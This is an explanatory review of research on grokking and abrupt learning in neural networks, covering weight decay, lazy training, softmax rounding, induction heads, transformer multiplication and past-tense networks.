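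Kumar and colleagues studied a task in which the target is the square of a hidden weighted sum of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this, but a network that adapts its features needs only about D. With a number of examples between those two, a lazy network, whose features barely change at first, can fit the examples without generalising, then generalise later once its features change. Their networks did this under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the total size of the weights rose throughout. The same happened on modular addition, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

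Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay directly, without changing the starting weights, by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features stay close to random for longer. A larger constant lengthened the delay and a small enough one removed it, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues conclude that large starting weights delay generalisation mainly because they make training lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, which smaller starting weights or larger targets can avoid.

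Grokking requires more than lazy training; the starting features must also suit the task badly. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the inputs random and changed only the labels. When the labels followed a pattern that the starting features fitted easily, the network generalised at once. With a harder pattern it grokked, and with an even harder one it never generalised.

None of this predicts when the change will come or why it is often steep. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a result about timing for networks with large starting weights and slight weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are α times their ordinary size and the strength of weight decay is λ. While the weights are large, small changes in their direction are enough to fit the examples. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks their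 overall size as αe^(−λt), which returns to the ordinary size at time

t = (ln α) / λ

For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this is about 4,600 units of time. Squaring α or halving λ doubles it. Until shortly before this time, the network gives the same answers as a fixed-feature model. Shortly afterwards, it reaches a solution that meets the basic conditions for having the smallest possible weights. As α increases, the change becomes ever shorter relative to the time before it.

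One example is a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5 per cent of its cells filled in. The fixed-feature solution puts 0 in every missing cell. The solution with small weights fills the missing cells correctly because it treats the whole table as the product of one column and one row. The training loss fell within about ten steps, but the held-out loss did not fall until about step one million.

However, a network with small weights has not always learned the right rule. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple network whose late solutions rely on as few inputs as possible. When the labels depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, 256 examples were enough for it to grok. When the true rule instead spread its weight over many inputs, the network found the right solution early but later replaced it with a wrong one, and held-out accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly 50. They call this misgrokking. The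 same caution applies to circuit efficiency, because the most efficient way to fit the training examples is only sometimes the rule that produced them.

The proof covers smooth networks whose output is zero at the start of training and scales in a regular way with their weights. In experiments on modular addition, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the rise in accuracy, as the formula implies. With no weight decay, the network still generalised perfectly, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast approach to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear.

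### Features change before accuracy does

A network's hidden activity can improve gradually well before its held-out accuracy does. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found this on modular addition, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. It examined the final layer separately from the layers that feed it, measuring how well the hidden activity separated inputs with different answers and how accurate a newly fitted final layer would be. Until held-out accuracy improved, the network's own final layer was biased towards the training examples. The early improvement in hidden activity contradicts the simplest form of the earlier lazy-to-rich account, which implies that a network's features hardly change until held-out accuracy is about to rise.

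*Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* also reports that features change early, in this case in image classification. The slopes that stay fixed in lazy training had changed considerably before accuracy on new images began to rise. But the separation between classes, which is the useful part of the change, improved rapidly at the same time as accuracy, whereas Chou and colleagues found gradual improvement in the arithmetic tasks.

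Chou and colleagues also reject a well-known case of grokking on images of handwritten digits. They found that an unusual training set-up had at first made the network's features worse, so the late rise in test accuracy was partly a recovery. Kumar and colleagues had used an example of this kind to show that their account extends beyond arithmetic, and that evidence now looks weaker.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, tested whether features from a long training run are useful in themselves. The model was a transformer whose encoder reads the digits of a number n and whose decoder writes the digits of the next number in the Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the encoder from a model trained to convergence on a small set of integers, froze it, and trained a new decoder on 1,000 integers.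 This decoder reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 per cent for one attached to a frozen random encoder. Features from the long run could therefore make up for scarce data. Because the frozen encoder came from the end of training, the result does not show when the features formed.

The study also shows that a classifier can read a feature from a network's hidden activity even if the network has not learned that feature. When the input was in base 8, a linear classifier could recover the remainder of n after division by 8 equally well from trained and random encoders, because that remainder is the last digit. Only features that combined several digits, such as the first digit of the answer, distinguished the trained encoder from the random one.

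### When rounding errors stop training

Many networks without weight decay memorise their examples and never generalise. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this to rounding in the softmax. In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. In a task with 113 possible answers, once the right answer's score is about 21 higher than every other score, the other 112 terms in the softmax sum are too small to register. The right answer's computed probability is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's score also becomes zero, so the example loses most of its effect on training.

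In networks learning modular addition, held-out accuracy stopped improving when the gradients for the correct answers began to reach zero. With less training data, this happened earlier, sometimes before held-out accuracy had improved at all. When Prieto and colleagues deliberately set these gradients to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

Scores become this large because increasing them lowers the loss without changing the answers. If the right answer to a two-way question scores 2 and the wrong answer scores 1, the loss is 0.313. Multiplying both scores by 10 cuts the loss to 0.000045, but this kind of scaling doesn't correct wrong answers on held-out examples. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same factor scales the scores in this way. Prieto and colleagues found that once their networks had fitted the training set, the weight changes pointed increasingly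 in the direction that enlarges the weights proportionally, with a similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

They tried three remedies, all without weight decay:

- **More precise arithmetic.** With 64-bit numbers, the right answer's lead in the example above can reach about 41 before the other terms disappear. This let held-out accuracy rise further, but did not rescue networks trained on the smallest datasets.
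- **A gentler softmax.** StableMax replaces e^z with z + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − z) for negative ones. For a score of 20, it gives 21 instead of about 485 million. Networks with two hidden layers then grokked on three standard tasks on which they had previously stayed at chance, and their weights grew substantially as they did so.
- **No growth along the existing weights.** A method called ⊥Grad removes the part of each weight change that only lengthens or shortens the list of weights. For weights (3, 4) and slopes (−5, −10), it uses the slopes (1.6, −1.2), which are at right angles to the weights. Networks trained this way generalised without first overfitting, and one reached 100 per cent held-out accuracy within 400 steps.

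The StableMax results show that rounding can stop grokking, and the ⊥Grad results suggest that the useless growth of scores causes much of the delay. On this view, weight decay helps because it opposes that growth. Prieto and colleagues also explain why Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay. Kumar's networks minimised squared error, which rises again if a score overshoots its target, so the scores could not grow without limit. However, deeper networks failed to generalise in the same settings.

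This account differs from circuit efficiency on what weight decay does, but it does not explain ungrokking, because growing scores would not make a network lose a correct rule when some of its training examples are removed. Both effects probably occur, with efficiency helping to determine which solution the network ends up with and score growth affecting how soon it gets there, if it does.

How easily the network can memorise the examples also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number in modular addition a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate symbol, training and held-out accuracy rose together. The delay in grokking arises when the network can easily memorise the examples in the form it receives them, and modular addition alone does not cause it.

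### Measured conditions

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how several settings affect the time to generalise. The study covered 384 combinations of task, width, training share, learning rate and weight decay for networks with two hidden layers, learning addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 passed 95 per cent held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted their times with a formula that multiplies together a power of each setting:

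| Setting | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on the time to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the table used for training | −2.04 | 4.1 times shorter |
| Weight decay | −0.64 | 1.6 times shorter |
| Learning rate | −0.50 | 1.4 times shorter |
| Width | −0.27 | 1.2 times shorter |

The formula fits moderately well, accounting for 73 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82 per cent when it allows the settings to affect one another. In one of these interactions, stronger weight decay made less difference when the network saw more of the table, which suggests that data and weight decay partly substitute for each other. Kataria trained each combination with only one seed, apart from ten that were repeated. The times in those repeats typically varied by about 8 per cent, and by up to 18 per cent in a case where the network only just generalised.

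The formula probably does not hold close to the smallest workable dataset. It implies that cutting the training share from 30 to 25 per cent lengthens the time by a factor of about 1.45. Power and colleagues found a factor of five to eight for the same cut, though with a different task and network. Kataria's smallest training share was 30 per cent. Some of the fitted runs generalised only 100 steps after memorising, so the exponents describe fast generalisation as well as long delays.

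Runs failed to generalise mainly when weight decay was low. Nearly all runs at strengths of 1.0 and above generalised, but fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorised solution is stable, and that more training would not help. This is unproven, because some runs at 0.1 did generalise and the others were trained for only 150,000 steps. In all 14 runs with a real delay that were examined more closely, the weights shrank between memorising and generalising, to a median of 42 per cent of their earlier size. This fits the efficiency account, but shrinking weights are not a general requirement, because some networks have grokked while their weights grew.

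Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. Lyu and colleagues found that beyond a certain strength it made even the training accuracy collapse. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, likewise found failures on both sides, in networks trained on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. In networks with four hidden layers, the result also depended on the activation function, the formula that converts a unit's total input into its output. They compared three such functions in two set-ups, with five seeds each:

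| Activation function | Narrower network, stronger weight decay | Wider network, weaker weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 grokked | 5 of 5, average delay 45,600 steps |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, average delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, average delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, average delay 242,700 | 2 of 5, average delay 188,000 |

Anyone who saw only the first set-up would conclude that GELU prevents grokking. Manir and Rupa suggest that the weight decay in that set-up was too strong for the GELU networks even to memorise. But the learning rate also differed between the set-ups, so the comparison does not isolate weight decay.

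The same results show that depth alone does not decide whether a network groks. In the first set-up, four of five networks with two hidden layers grokked, none with four did, and three of five with eight did. However, the eight-layer networks were wider and had shortcut connections and normalisation to stabilise training, and the four-layer GELU networks all succeeded in the other set-up. Transformers took 50,800 steps on average to generalise after memorising and plain layered networks took 45,600, but this difference may not be due to architecture, because each type had its own optimiser (the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes), learning rate and weight decay.

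In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) attribute the delay to the optimiser. The common optimiser AdamW takes shorter steps for weights whose recent slopes have been large. Acharya and Dhakal propose that the rule lies in a narrow valley of the loss, and that the network's steps overshoot this valley until enough large slopes have accumulated to shorten them. In a network learning addition modulo 41, the curvature at the rule was 721 times the limit for the initial step size. They found no generalisation for moduli below 23 and no delay from 67 upwards, and they argue that grokking needs an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW. But Kumar and colleagues observed grokking modulo 13, 17 and 19 with plain gradient descent. The lower limit of 23 and the need for an adaptive optimiser therefore seem specific to Acharya and Dhakal's set-up.

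Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, instead derive the delay from the time training takes to move from memorised solutions to rule solutions. In their model, memorised solutions form a shell around a core of rule solutions, which have smaller weights. A penalty on the weights pulls the network towards the core, while the randomness of small batches perturbs its path. The model predicts the effects of learning rate, batch size and penalty strength, but it does not cover networks that grok without a penalty.

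### Losing the rule after learning it

Ungrokking and misgrokking both occur while the network still fits its training examples, but another kind of failure ruins training accuracy as well. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi studied this failure in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), using transformers that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained the hidden weights with Muon, a recent optimiser, and the input and output weights with AdamW. Muon's steps stay almost the same size even when the gradients become tiny, so the hidden weights keep moving long after the loss has nearly vanished.

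In all five ordinary runs, training and held-out accuracy later fell below 90 per cent together. Janati and colleagues then restarted the same runs from step 6,000, after they had grokked, and calculated the loss and its slopes more accurately. None of the restarted runs had failed this way by step 100,000, and their lowest measured held-out accuracy was 98.86 per cent. All five runs still failed when the hidden learning rate was reduced tenfold without correcting the arithmetic.

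Janati and colleagues saved each network immediately before and after the single update that broke it, then swapped parts between the two versions to find the damage. The old output layer still worked with the new hidden activity, but the new output layer gave many wrong answers with the old hidden activity. They also fitted fresh output layers to the failed networks, using only training examples, and these reached 98.2 to 100 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. The same procedure reached at most 0.23 per cent on untrained networks and 1.12 per cent on networks that had only memorised. The hidden layers had therefore kept the information needed for the right answers, but the output layer no longer used it correctly.

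The cause appears to be a small arithmetic error that the optimiser amplifies. The slopes for the 113 scores should add up to zero, because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the loss is near zero, rounding makes the sum slightly wrong. AdamW rescales each weight's change separately, so an error common to all the answers can favour some of them. The average hidden activity, which multiplies the output weights, had also become very large by this point. A modest change in those weights therefore added a fixed amount to the scores of particular answers, whatever the input. In one run, this shift alone reduced held-out accuracy from 100 per cent to 0.93 per cent.

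Using accurate slopes only for the update that broke the network did not prevent any of the five failures, so the problem had been building before that update. Janati and colleagues could not separate the effect of the growing activity from that of the optimiser's accumulated history.

Accurate arithmetic does not prevent every collapse. With an added step that rescales the hidden activity to a standard size, all four runs failed despite the corrected loss. The damage in those runs was in the input weights, and fresh output layers recovered between 2.65 and 93.82 per cent accuracy. Four of the seven AdamW configurations that grokked also lost accuracy later, so the problem is not limited to Muon. Some collapses are brief. In one Muon run, held-out accuracy dropped from 100 to 19 per cent within ten steps and was back at 99.9 per cent within 300 more. A researcher who tests a network only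 occasionally could miss such a collapse, or mistake it for a permanent loss of the rule.

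## Skills that need several parts to work together

Some skills need two or more parts of a network to work together, and no part lowers the loss much by itself. The best-studied example in transformers is the induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" has just occurred again, the circuit raises the score of "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the circuit is not a memorised table of word pairs. It works whatever A and B are, even in sequences of random tokens, so it is a clear case of rule-like generalisation.

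### How an induction head works

Searching the text for earlier copies of A is not enough, because the answer is one position further on. The circuit gets round this with two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies its identity into the current position, next to the current token's own identity. For the text "A B C A", this gives:

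| Position | Token | Predecessor recorded there | Does the predecessor match the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | No |
| 2 | B | A | Yes |
| 3 | C | B | No |
| 4 (current) | A | C | No |

At position 4, the head in the later layer forms a query from the current token, A, and compares that query with keys built from the recorded predecessors. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends to it and copies its token, B, to the output.

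### Why one part alone earns little

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reduced this circuit to a few numbers. The network sees eight items, each followed by its label, and then one more item whose label it must give. One of the eight items belongs to the same class as the last one, so the network can find it and copy its label. Let p be the share of first-layer attention that the right label gives to the item before it, and let m be how strongly the second layer responds to a match. In Reddy's simplified formula, the last item then gives the right label this share of its attention:

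e^(mp) / (e^(mp) + 16)

| Previous-token share p | Matching strength m | Attention on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (untrained) | 0 (untrained) | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.11 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 90% |

Even a nearly perfect previous-token head achieves nothing without matching, and strong matching achieves little without that head. The formula multiplies m by p, so each speeds up the other's growth, as in the two-weight network. The exponential makes the rise steeper. The output layers are a third part, and they must learn to turn the attended label into an answer.

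### The bump in the loss of language models

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. They also measured how much the models benefited from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4, meaning the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference then stayed near that level for the rest of training.

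Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump, the only stretch of the curve where it fell more steeply than before or after. Single-layer models, which can't pass information from one head to a later one, showed none of these changes.

The models' predictions changed as an induction head would cause them to. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after it had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Such errors are good evidence of a rule, because the models applied the pattern even where it gave the wrong answer.

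All this could still be coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to build. In the modified models, each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key, so a head could find "the token after A" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones, and it did. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads also removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

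The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and did not disable attention heads in them. They also acknowledge that something else might have changed at the same time, such as a general ability to pass information between layers, which would help many circuits at once. But not all attention patterns form together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared induction heads with attention sinks, heads that send much of their attention to the marker at the start of a text. In models with about a billion weights, trained on a web dataset called DCLM, one formed after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other.

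### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) directly tested the idea of interacting parts in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. It first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent from guessing among all five labels. After a plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on image classes and label pairs it had not trained on.

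Singh and colleagues then repeated the training but held some of the network's internal activity at ideal values from the first step. These runs used a single second-layer head. If a plateau occurs because several parts depend on one another to develop, supplying some of them should shorten it, and supplying all but one should remove it.

| Part supplied from the start | Part still to learn | Fall in the loss |
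|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying the label | Steeper, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
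| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

The plateau therefore depends on three parts: recording the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. Supplying the copying step sped up learning considerably, although researchers had often assumed that copying was easy. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching only, and adding labels slowed copying only, but either change delayed the jump in the full network. These experiments provide stronger evidence than watching quantities rise together, although they used a small network and an artificial task. Yüksel and colleagues also found parts developing together, with their transformer learning each attention pattern at the same stage as the output weights that used it.

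The same study shows how the usual test of a circuit, disabling it to see whether the answers fail, can mislead. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Disabling the strongest lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, even though that head alone could reach 98 per cent accuracy. A researcher who disabled one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

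Reddy ran a similar experiment to find out what starts the process. The task had 32 possible labels, eight of which appeared in each sequence. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of those eight at random, which is right one time in eight instead of one in 32, and then it jumped. During the slow phase, the last item began to attend more to labels in general, but this did not cause the jump, which still happened when Reddy removed that ability from the simplified model.

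The slow phase itself did matter. Reddy removed it by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every sequence. This looks like an easier task, but only two of six runs learned the rule, and the other four settled slowly on a poor solution. The formula for the loss gives the reason. With L possible labels and N pairs in each sequence, the initial slope for the strength of the output layer is

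−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

For L = 32 and N = 8, the slope is about −0.044, so training strengthens the output layer from the start, and the attention layers eventually benefit. For L = 8, the slope is zero, and the network starts at a saddle point from which one path leads to the rule and another to the poor solution. A modest early success can therefore determine whether a network reaches the full skill.

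### A flat region and a cliff

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated how long training should take to produce an abrupt switch in how a transformer makes predictions. Their sequences move among ten states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence can have its own probabilities, so the network has to estimate them from the sequence itself. It first predicts each state according to how often that state has occurred in the sequence. Much later in training, it abruptly switches to predicting the states that have tended to follow the current one, which requires an induction head.

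Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until two numbers accounted for nearly all of the change. One, δ, measures how strongly the first layer favours the previous state, and the other, β, measures the strength of matching in the second layer. The network starts near δ = β = 0, where the loss is almost flat as a function of the two numbers. When both reach about 1, the loss drops sharply because softmax attention then concentrates rapidly on the right positions.

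A rough calculation makes the starting point a saddle: the loss depends on the product βδ, so it falls if both numbers become positive but also if both become negative. Only the positive direction leads to an induction head. A more careful calculation shows that the flat region tilts slightly that way, because of two weak correlations in the data:

- **The tilt in δ.** A sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. With ten states, the average probability is about 10.8 per cent instead of 10. This gives the network a small reason to attend to the previous state.
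- **The tilt in β.** A position just after an earlier copy of the current state has at least that one copy among the states before it. Before the first layer has learned to pick out the previous state, it averages over everything so far, and this average contains slightly more of the current state at such positions. This gives the second layer a small reason to match.

The tilts are tiny. For sequences of 1,024 states, the slope for δ is only about 0.00003. But they always push in the same direction, like the push on the relevant weights in sparse parity, so the network does not need a lucky fluctuation.

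Gibson and colleagues tested two predictions of this account. First, they removed the tilt in δ by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, so that δ could grow only through its product with β. Since β grows in proportion to time, δ should then grow with the square of time, and it did. Second, they predicted that the wait should grow roughly as N/log N, where N is the sequence length, so going from 256 to 1,024 states should make it a little over three times as long. Simulations matched this prediction, both in the simplified network and in a more standard transformer trained to predict only the last state. The formula did not hold for more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position, so it can't yet be used to predict when a language model will form induction heads.

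Two other papers support the idea that the process is gradual and involves few parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task of this type, and found that training changed only three effective parameters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples had contributed to induction heads in a language model. The heads' scores jumped, but no special batch of data had set off the jump. Influential examples were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95 per cent of the examples during the jump.

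### Why multiplication stalls

Multiplying two four-digit numbers in one pass also needs several parts, and there the process can stop halfway. Take 2,345 × 6,789 = 15,920,205. Each digit of the answer comes from a column of partial products plus a carry from the column to its right:

| Digit, from the right | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
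| 1 | 5×9 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 5×8, 4×9 | 76 | 4 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 5×7, 4×8, 3×9 | 94 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| 4 | 5×6, 4×7, 3×8, 2×9 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| 5 | 4×6, 3×7, 2×8 | 61 | 11 | 72 | 2 |
| 6 | 3×6, 2×7 | 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 |
| 7 | 2×6 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fifth digit depends on 13 of the 16 partial products, three directly and ten through the carry. The next column needs only the running sum, whose last digit is written down and whose remaining digits are the carry.

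Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. It got about 81 per cent of digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. Accuracy on the training problems was just as low, so the network had not memorised them. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer network did no better.

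To find what the failed network lacked, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits did not respond to all the input digits they should depend on. The running sums were also much harder to read from the failed network's hidden activity than from that of a successful network with the same architecture.

The successful network learned from worked solutions that at first included the intermediate products and totals. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass until only the question and answer were left. The network then answered every test problem correctly. Its first-layer heads each attended to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product at that position. Its second-layer heads collected the products they needed from these positions. As with an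 induction head, what the first layer stores is useful only if the second layer retrieves it.

Bai and colleagues then found a way to train the network without any worked solutions. They attached a simple linear output to each of two second-layer heads and trained it to give the running sum for each digit. The total loss became

loss on the answer + λ × average squared error in the running sums

where λ sets how much the second term counts. With this extra signal the same two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy, learning the outer digits first and then working inwards. The remedy shows that the network could represent the solution and that gradient descent could reach it. But it also tells the network which intermediate result to compute, which is a large part of the rule.

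### Later results on multiplication

Bai and colleagues concluded that direct training gets stuck in a local optimum. A later experiment suggests that whether it does depends on how the problem is written. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit multiplications, without worked steps or any extra training signal. Without spaces between the digits, the network got 1 per cent of answers right. With spaces, three runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. The networks again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

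Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help by letting the network represent one digit of the answer and predict the next at different positions. A transformer predicts each token from its activity at the previous position, so without spaces it has to do both at the same position. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may help it line up columns. The comparison includes only one run without spaces. The researchers also chose training problems so that those with many carries were well represented.

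The network did show signs of a real carrying procedure. At the space before each digit, its activity lay on a ring, and the position round the ring corresponded to the carry. In one test, this activity was inserted from one problem into another with the same column sum, or nearly the same, but a different carry. The fourth digit from the right changed to fit the inserted carry in up to 84 per cent of cases, even though a later layer could still have corrected it. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one. A slightly misread carry would produce such errors, but so could a slightly misread digit.

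Zichao Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, and argues that the distant dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei placed the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated steps between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the step from numbers of up to six bits, and then made no errors when tested on 4,096-bit numbers. However, its training examples showed the correct result of each step, so it did not have to discover the procedure from finished answers. Five other architectures, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. Wei also cites work by Qiu and colleagues that combined several training techniques to raise accuracy on five-digit multiplication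 from 0 to 99.9 per cent, so the line format does not always prevent a network from learning to multiply.

Writing out the working does not help if one step still has to combine too much. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small models to write down each partial product before answering, and they got none of the multi-digit multiplications right. For 983 × 43, one model correctly found all six products, from 36,000 down to 9, but gave their total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add them all in one step, with nowhere to write a running total.

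## How the number and variety of examples decide between rote and rule

A network trained on modular addition replaces its stored answers with the rule only if its dataset exceeds a critical size. In the 1980s, psychologists began arguing over a similar idea about networks that learned to form the English past tense. Most English verbs follow a rule (walk, walked), but many of the most common ones do not (go, went), so a learner has to learn the rule and memorise the exceptions. Children often say "went" at first, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually settle on "went". Their accuracy on irregular verbs therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and researchers take the errors in the dip as a sign that the child has begun to generalise.

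### The past-tense networks

David Rumelhart and James McClelland built the best-known early network of this kind in 1986. One set of units represented fragments of the verb stem's sound, another represented fragments of the past tense, and a single layer of weights connected them. The network first got regular and irregular verbs right, then added the regular ending to irregular stems ("bringed"), and finally mastered both. It also formed past tenses for verbs outside its training set. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out the rules, or even that rules exist.

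Two years later, Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* with a long list of the network's faults. For example, it could not represent certain words, and it could learn rules that no human language has. They also argued that an abrupt change in the training set produced the dip. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others at once, most of them regular. If this jump caused the dip, the network's stages are no evidence that gradual training can cause a qualitative shift.

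To remove the jump, Plunkett and Marchman (1991) trained networks with a hidden layer on the whole vocabulary from the start. Accuracy on some irregular verbs still dipped, but the networks got only about 84 per cent of regular verbs right. *Selective attention in the acquisition of the past tense* (Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell, 1996) describes Plunkett and Marchman's 1993 simulations, which used a growing vocabulary. A network with 30 hidden units first learned 20 verbs to 100 per cent accuracy, and Plunkett and Marchman then gradually added more, towards a total of 500. By the end, the network got 97 to 98 per cent of the regular verbs right.

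Plunkett and Marchman tested the network on both trained and new verbs at successive points in training. At first it reproduced the trained verbs by rote. As its vocabulary grew, it began to treat verbs systematically and to make mistakes on irregular ones. The timing of this shift depended on how many regular and irregular verbs the training set contained, and the errors reflected the sound patterns that groups of irregular verbs share.

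Jackson and colleagues used the same database, with this mix of verbs:

| Type of verb | Example | Number of verbs | Frequency of each, relative to a regular verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | pat, patted | 410 | 1 |
| Vowel change | ring, rang | 68 | 5 |
| No change | hit, hit | 20 | 2 |
| Arbitrary | go, went | 2 | 100 |

Regular verbs make up 82 per cent of this vocabulary but, at these frequencies, only 41 per cent of the network's training examples. They can still dominate because they all take the same ending, so training on one slightly lowers the error on the rest. Training on "go" does little for any other verb, which is why an exception needs so much repetition. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, separately varied the number of verbs in each class, their frequencies and their sound patterns. All three affected whether rule-like behaviour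 emerged.

### The dispute over the growing vocabulary

In *The acquisition of the English past tense in children* (1995), Gary Marcus argued that the dip in Plunkett and Marchman's simulation came only after an abrupt change in the training regimen, whereas children's dips need no abrupt change in what they hear. He also found that the network's errors differed from children's. Children add the regular ending to vowel-change verbs ("ringed") more often than to no-change verbs ("hitted"), and they wrongly regularise verbs more often than they wrongly apply an irregular pattern. The network did the reverse in both cases. Rumelhart and McClelland's older and cruder network matched children better on both counts.

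These mismatches matter for a theory of how children learn, but only the complaint about the training regimen bears on whether a network can shift from rote to rule. Jackson and colleagues had a related worry that the experimenter chose which verbs the network attended to and held back the others until it had learned the first 20 perfectly.

They replaced the growing vocabulary with a simple model of attention. All 500 verbs were available from the start. In the most successful version, the network sampled eight verbs at a time, in proportion to their frequency, and trained only on the one with the largest error. All five networks learned every verb within 125,000 weight updates. Networks with ordinary training got 85 per cent of the regular verbs right after the same number of updates, and only 95 per cent after 500,000. The accuracy of the networks with selective attention also dipped as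 they regularised some irregular verbs but not others, which is closer to what children do than suddenly getting them all wrong.

This answers the objection that the dip occurs only if an experimenter rearranges the vocabulary. The mix of training examples still changes over time, but the network's own errors now drive the change, because it stops training on verbs once they become easy.

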